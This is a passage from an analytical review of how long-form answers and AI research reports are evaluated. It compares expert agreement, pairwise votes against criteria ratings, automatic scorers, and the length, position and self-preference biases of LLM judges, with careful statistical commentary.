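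1. **Random questions, overall ranking only.** Two experts ranked the reports for each of 200 questions, which gave 600 pairs of reports. One three-way ranking took 45 to 50 minutes, or about $25 of an expert's time.
2. **Near-experts, separate ratings and a ranking.** The four computer scientists each picked five benchmark questions in or near their specialty. They ticked irrelevant paragraphs, rated coverage from 1 to 5 and checked the citations for five to eight central claims before ranking the reports. This took 90 minutes, or about $47.
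3. **Deep experts, separate ratings and a ranking.** All five experts did the same for five questions that they wrote themselves, on subjects they knew intimately.

In the first setting, the two experts gave the same verdict on 55.0% of pairs. Hwang and colleagues report that agreement rises to 82.9% if pairs where one expert called a tie and the other preferred an answer earn half credit. That can't be right, because half credit for all the remaining 45% of pairs would raise the total to only 77.5%. Full credit would explain the number. In that case, only one expert called a tie on about 28% of pairs, the experts chose opposite winners on about 17%, and half credit would give 69% agreement. That would be close to the 73% for WebGPT's contractors, which was calculated with half credit.

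The LLM judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.40 with the experts' rankings of whole systems, but only 0.25 with their rankings of individual reports. The 0.40 is based on only six systems, and it rises to 0.70 without Elicit, which the judge ranked second and the experts fifth. Hwang and colleagues had put all the reports into one format, which may have made Elicit's harder to read.

The next table shows how often the judge's scores matched the experts' choice of winner, or their tie, in the other two settings. The "ranking" columns compare each score with the experts' overall ranking, and the "separate" columns compare it with their ratings of the same quality.

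| Judge's score | Near-experts, ranking | Near-experts, separate | Deep experts, ranking | Deep experts, separate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall | 65.0% | 66.7% | 57.3% | 58.7% |
| Coverage | 25.0% | 58.3% | 25.3% | 60.0% |
| Relevance | 31.7% | 43.3% | 22.7% | 54.7% |
| Citation precision | 53.3% | 50.0% | 49.3% | 50.7% |
| Citation recall | 43.3% | 63.3% | 49.3% | 53.3% |

The coverage row is the best argument for separate ratings. The judge's coverage score would look useless from the rankings alone, where its agreement with the experts was 25%. When the same experts rated coverage itself, agreement was about 60%. The score measured something close to what the experts meant by coverage, but coverage didn't decide which report they liked best.

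The experts' priorities also seemed to differ, as in the example of the two judges. One expert's rankings most closely matched their own ratings of relevance and coverage, while another's depended far more on citation recall. But each expert ranked the reports for at most ten questions in these settings, so some of the variation is probably due to chance.

### Near-experts and deep experts

The judge's overall score agreed with the near-experts' separate ratings on 66.7% of pairs and with the deep experts' on 58.7%. Hwang and colleagues conclude that the judge can estimate a general researcher's assessment of a report but can't yet match a specialist's.

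The samples are too small to establish this, at 40 of 60 pairs against 44 of 75. Even if every pair were independent, the 8-point difference would have a 95% interval from about −8 to +24 points. The real uncertainty is larger because each question's ranking produced three pairs, and there were only 20 questions in one setting and 25 in the other. The gap also doesn't hold for every quality. Agreement on relevance was 11 points higher with deep experts, but agreement on coverage was about the same.

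The settings differed in other ways too. The mathematician took part only as a deep expert. The deep experts used their own questions, and the automatic list of required points may have suited those questions less well than the benchmark's. Falcon also replaced Elicit for the deep experts. Since Elicit was a steady source of disagreement with the judge, this change probably raised the deep experts' agreement, so it probably doesn't explain why their agreement was lower.

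Even a real gap would not show whether the expert or the judge was right. Only one expert ranked the reports for each question in these two settings, so we can't tell whether a second expert would have agreed with the first or with the judge. In a follow-up, experts reviewed 151 cases where they had disagreed with the judge about relevance, seeing the judge's reasoning where it existed. In both settings, they kept their own verdict only 15 to 17% of the time. When deep experts didn't keep theirs, they mostly called the matter subjective instead of accepting the judge's verdict.

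The result suggests that a developer who tests an LLM judge only against people working near their specialty could overestimate how well it would satisfy specialists.

### The case for keeping overall preference

Overall preference is cheaper to collect, and under some conditions it separates good answers from bad ones better than a detailed form. For *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to complete 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, so they knew which version was supposed to be better. They then had 51 practising lawyers assess the work. The lawyers used a detailed list of criteria to score the work on some tasks and compared pairs of answers on the others.

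| | Pairwise comparison | List of criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-quality version came out ahead | 66.9% | 54.2% |
| Rank correlation with the intended order, after pooling | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.92 minutes | 4.73 minutes |

A single vote is weak evidence about the answers the voter compared, but votes become useful when pooled. Each pair of quality levels received about 17 votes per task. If each vote has a two-in-three chance of being right, the majority of 17 is right about 93% of the time.

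The comparison overstates the pairwise method's advantage, though, because the better versions were usually longer. Yang and colleagues ran 300 more comparisons in which they reversed which version was longer, and estimated that length accounted for about 66% of the preference advantage above chance. Without that effect, the better version would win about 56% of votes, barely more than the 54.2% for the criteria, which length may also have raised. Yang and colleagues point out that in legal work, length can be a by-product of covering more cases. The criteria also weren't written to detect the differences that the prompts introduced, and about three-quarters of the comparisons on single criteria were ties. But when the versions did differ on a criterion, the result showed what made one better, unlike a vote.

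Overall preference is also fairly robust for ranking systems that differ clearly. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compared the votes of experts and crowdworkers on the same pairs of answers. Even where each group was unanimous, the two groups picked opposite winners on 9.2% of pairs. Both groups still ranked the six models in the same order, because the disagreements largely cancelled out. Jha calculates that if ten models were spread over the same range, and so were closer together, switching between groups would change the order with a probability of 0.86.

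Hwang and colleagues likewise found that two experts agreed 73.1% of the time when comparing the best system with the worst, but only 55.3% of the time when comparing the two best.

The 2021 comparison of relevant and random documents was of this harder kind, because the two sets of answers were nearly alike.

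## Checking automatic scorers against human judgments

Comparing two long answers takes a person between two minutes and half an hour, so developers want software that makes the same choices. To test a scorer, researchers take pairs of answers that people have already compared and count how often the scorer picks the same answer as the people did. Random guessing would match about half of the votes. The test treats every human vote as correct, which is a problem if the voters could not tell which answer was better.

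### The 2023 test

Xu and colleagues ran this test on 3,478 pairs. WebGPT's contractors had judged 2,560 of them, the 2021 volunteers 789 and the 2023 experts 129. (The experts had judged 140 pairs. Their kappas imply that the two-person panels in physics and economics split on about 11, which would have left those pairs without a winner.)

The table shows the percentage of human votes that some of the scorers matched. BERTScore compares an answer with the reference using word vectors, so it can recognise a paraphrase. The two trained scorers, a small model called Longformer and a version of GPT-3, learned from other WebGPT comparisons.

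| Scorer | Experts | WebGPT, human against model | WebGPT, two model answers | 2021 study, human against model | 2021 study, two model answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 58 | 53 | 53 | 43 | 52 |
| BERTScore | 57 | 57 | 51 | 46 | 61 |
| Always the longer answer | 68 | 52 | 57 | 61 | 48 |
| Trained Longformer | 67 | 62 | 59 | 60 | 62 |
| Trained GPT-3 | 69 | 55 | 59 | 60 | 51 |
| Always the human answer | – | 61 | – | 81 | – |
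| Another person | 80 | 73 | 73 | – | – |

ROUGE-L matched between 43% and 58% of the votes. The 43% comes from comparisons of the 2021 system with the reference answers, and over 419 pairs it is clearly worse than chance. The system had outscored even the longest reference answers on ROUGE-L, but the volunteers preferred the reference four times in five.

A scorer can also do well on these pairs for the wrong reason. One scorer, based on how predictable a text is to the language model GPT-2, matched only 28% of the same 419 votes. Reversing its rankings would have matched 72%, more than either trained scorer did, probably because predictability separates Reddit users' writing from the 2021 system's.

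A scorer can exceed the 80% agreement between experts shown in the last row. Two experts agree 80% of the time if each picks the consensus answer about 89% of the time, so a scorer that always picked the consensus would match a single expert 89% of the time. The scorers therefore fell further short of the best possible result than a comparison with 80% suggests.

### What the length result means

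Always choosing the longer answer matched 68% of the expert votes and the trained GPT-3 matched 69%, a difference of about one pair. Either figure could be off by 8 points, because there were only 129 pairs. The expert votes therefore provide no evidence that the trained scorers had learned anything about quality beyond answer length. The other four sets of votes provide some evidence, since the Longformer beat the length rule by 10 points on one set and 14 on another, and roughly tied with it on the remaining two.

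The result also raises a question about the human judgments. In economics and law, where the experts preferred the model 90% of the time, its median answer was 105 words in economics and 112 in law, compared with 66 and 73 for the Reddit answers. In history, they mostly preferred the human answers, which were much longer. We can't tell from these votes whether the experts valued length itself or completeness. Comparing pairs of answers that say the same things at different lengths could separate the two.

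Xu and colleagues found that scorers for a single quality can beat scorers for overall preference. QAFactEval, which checks an answer against documents, matched 69% of the WebGPT contractors' votes on factual accuracy, compared with 57% for length. But the contractors had judged accuracy by whether the quotations supported the answer, which is nearly what QAFactEval computes. QAFactEval matched 50% to 54% of votes on overall preference.

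They also tried an early LLM judge, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, on 49 pairs where all the experts had agreed. It chose the same answer as the experts in about 40 pairs, including all 13 in history. This overstates the judge's general accuracy, since unanimous pairs are easier to judge.

### Ratings and reference answers

*An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* used ratings instead of votes. Annotators rated 2,079 answers by seven language models for correctness and informativeness, and could see a reference answer as they did so. None of the questions came from ELI5. The table shows the rank correlation of three scorers with the human ratings.

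| Questions | ROUGE-L | GPT-4o as judge | GPT-4o with more detailed instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| WikiEval: facts from Wikipedia | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| ASQA: ambiguous factual questions | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.55 |
| ANTIQUE: open questions from Yahoo! Answers | −0.08 | 0.83 | 0.85 |

ROUGE-L was useful only for questions with closed, factual answers. It was useless on ANTIQUE, the set most like ELI5, where 31% of the questions ask for a reason. The 0.85 correlation for GPT-4o is probably too high. Its correlation within each of the seven models averages 0.71, so the higher figure seems to come from pooling all the answers, which raises the correlation if GPT-4o can tell strong models from weak ones. Each answer got only one rating per quality, for a total of 4,158, so the ratings can't show how well two annotators would have agreed.

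Fan, Ling and colleagues gave human judges a reference to compare against in *LFQA-E*, a benchmark of 7,323 comparisons. The English comparisons use recent questions from the subreddit, and the Chinese ones use exam questions. Experts first checked that each reference covered the points needed to answer the question. Ten annotators then looked for those points in both answers and picked the more complete one or declared a tie. They took about seven minutes per comparison, and their kappa was about 0.65, as high as that of the best field in the 2023 study.

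Automatic scorers did badly on this benchmark. Averaged over the two languages, choosing the longer answer matched 47.7% of the verdicts, ROUGE 52.6% and GPT-5 62.5%. Three people with doctorates scored between 73% and 80%. One cause of the scorers' low agreement was ties, on which the best LLM judge agreed with the annotators only 9.2% of the time in English and 14.6% in Chinese. Ties also hurt the length rule, which almost never produces one. If about 14% of the English pairs were ties, the rule's 42.8% on English questions would amount to chance on the rest. Length predicted the experts' votes in 2023 but probably predicts little once judges look for specific points. The researchers also deliberately picked answers of similar quality, which makes any rule look worse.

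*LFQA-E* reports how well LLM judges predict the experts' votes on the 2023 pairs. GPT-5 matched 68.9% of the votes, about as many as a word count did. GPT-4o matched 70.0%, and the best judge, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, matched 74.2%.

### Where the 1.3 million labels came from

*LFQA-HP-1M* is far larger than any of these, but it contains no new votes. The researchers used a language model to pick out the long-form questions from existing collections. Most of the labels come from forum scores, and the rest are votes from Chatbot Arena and the 2023 collection, which includes the 2021 volunteers' votes. The labels therefore probably include some of the two-minute judgments by computer science students.

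The tests use a sample of 5,074 pairs, 70% of them from forum scores. The researchers describe the 750 pairs from the 2023 collection as balanced between experts and non-experts. An even split would need 375 expert judgments, but the 2023 study collected only 260, so experts must account for less than half of the pairs, or some of their judgments must be repeated.

A linear model gives each answer nine scores, for qualities such as coherence, completeness and grammar, and predicts the winner from the weighted differences. On this sample, it matched 68.3% of the labels, compared with 69.4% for GPT-4o, 68.4% for Llama 4 and 68.3% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. With roughly 1,400 test pairs, a one-point gap could easily be due to chance. Giving GPT-4o definitions of the nine qualities raised its agreement only to 69.8%.

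The linear model is less simple than it sounds, because language models produce several of its nine inputs, including coherence and completeness. Still, an LLM judge's single verdict predicted these labels no better than this fixed weighting of separate scores, and people can inspect the weights.

### Length, order and consistency

LLM judges have their own biases. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, three of them chose the longer answer more often than people did. GPT-4o disagreed with the human label on 419 test pairs. In 248 of these it chose the longer answer and people preferred the shorter one, and in the other 171 the reverse happened. It therefore chose the longer answer in 77 more pairs than people did, or about 6% of all the pairs. Gemini had a similar lean (248 against 184) and Llama 4 a smaller one (232 against 199).

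Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, analysed 12,249 votes by researchers on pairs of cited answers to scientific questions. Their regression held the number of citations and the amount of unique content fixed. Each standard deviation of extra length lowered an answer's chance of winning by an estimated 1.2 percentage points, which is indistinguishable from zero. Two of the four LLM judges they tested, Gemma and Qwen, strongly preferred longer answers on the same pairs. Adding an instruction meant to counter the length bias changed at most 3% of any judge's verdicts.

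*SciArena* (2025) is a public site where researchers vote on answers to their own questions. The best LLM judge there, OpenAI's o3, matched 65.1% of their votes.

The order of the answers can also affect a judge's choice. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation*, showed each pair of answers to a judge twice, swapping their order the second time, and counted how often the judge chose the same position both times. On creative writing, GPT-4o-mini did this on 78.7% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. GPT-5.2 did it on 55.6% of medical review pairs, while Kimi K2.6 did it on only 10.6% of the creative writing pairs and 23.3% of the medical review pairs.

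*LFQA-HP-1M* also swapped the order, but measured only the change in accuracy, which was at most 2 points. This test can miss the bias completely, because a judge that always picks the first answer is right about half the time in either order.

A judge can also prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. On triples where such a cycle was possible, GPT-4o produced one 4.7% of the time, Llama 4 12.2% and Gemini 15.3%. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all triples, or in half of those where the first two judgments form a chain (A over B, B over C). Small spelling changes chosen to fool a different model lowered GPT-4o's accuracy from 69% to roughly 62%.

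LLM judges also favor their own writing. In *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, Gemini 2.0 rated its own answers above one rival's in 47% of comparisons, while GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 each did so in 26%. All three judges still ranked the models in the same order. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) lists further biases from earlier work, towards tidily formatted answers and answers that express no uncertainty.

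On much longer texts, automatic judges are close to guessing on average. The benchmark by Chen, Dong and colleagues has outputs averaging 9,250 tokens and uses expert judgments as the standard. Eight judge set-ups, each tested with and without extra guidance, averaged 56% accuracy, and the best reached 67%. In one case, a chemist asked how to simulate an electric field when the orientation of the molecule is uncertain. The report was 12,000 tokens long but spent only a few sentences on the orientation. Qwen3-Max gave it 9.26, while the human score was 5.87.

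### Why matching the votes can reward the wrong scorer

Suppose one answer in each pair is more accurate and one is longer, and these are the same answer in a share $c$ of the pairs. A share $s$ of the votes goes to the longer answer whatever it says, and the rest go to the more accurate one. A perfect fact-checker and a word counter then match these shares of the votes:

$$M_{\text{fact}} = (1-s) + sc, \qquad M_{\text{length}} = s + (1-s)c$$

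The difference, $M_{\text{length}} - M_{\text{fact}}$, is $(2s-1)(1-c)$. When more than half of the votes follow length, the word counter matches more votes than the fact-checker, unless the longer answer is always the more accurate one. With $s = 0.7$ and $c = 0.5$, the fact-checker matches 65% of the votes and the word counter 85%. A developer who chose between them by this test would reject the fact-checker, even though it judges accuracy perfectly.

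Real voters don't divide so neatly, and length stands in for any surface feature. But the example shows why a match rate of 65% to 70% is hard to interpret, since either the scorer or the votes may be poor. Collecting many more votes of the same kind would reduce the sampling error but wouldn't solve this problem.

*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) makes the same argument about LLM judges. People asked to choose between two answers will pick one even when they have no real preference, so a judge's agreement with those choices is not evidence that it is accurate. A model trained on the judge's verdicts then learns to produce answers the judge rates highly, and so inherits the flaw.

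LLM judges' bias does not come entirely from the human votes used to test them, though the test results depend heavily on who voted. On SciArena, the researchers who voted showed no preference for length but the LLM judges did, so a test on those votes would count against a judge that favors length.

### Tests that depend less on the voters

Using expert votes only partly solves the problem. The length rule did best of all on the 2023 expert votes. The choice of expert can also change the result. In *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, the LLM judge appeared to agree slightly more with near-experts than with specialists, though the samples were small.

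Planted errors avoid the problem because the researchers know the right verdict in advance. For *DeepFact*, they altered real sentences from research reports, for example by reversing cause and effect or dropping a qualification. They only had to confirm that the change made the sentence wrong, which takes much less expertise than checking an arbitrary claim. They used four altered claims for every supported one and hid both kinds among the other claims.

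The experts scored 60.8% on this hidden set, lower than the 80% they would have scored by rejecting every claim, since four-fifths of the claims had been altered. Given that ratio, they must have missed between a quarter and a half of the planted errors. Their accuracy rose to 90.9% over four rounds in which AI systems challenged the existing verdicts with evidence and the experts decided who was right. Votes from people who have weighed evidence on both sides are therefore a better standard than unaided votes, even from the same people.

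Planted errors test a scorer only on the mistakes that the researchers thought to plant. A scorer that detects all of them may still be unable to tell a clear explanation from a confusing one.

Checkable facts work in a similar way. One part of the benchmark by Chen, Dong and colleagues asks judges whether the final answer to a reasoning problem is correct, which is not a matter of taste. Judges were right 55% of the time unaided and 82% when they had the correct answer. ELI5 questions rarely have such a final answer, so a scorer for them would need a reference list of points, as in *LFQA-E*, or planted errors. A list brings back some of the old difficulty, because the English references in *LFQA-E* are still top-ranked Reddit answers, even if experts have checked them.
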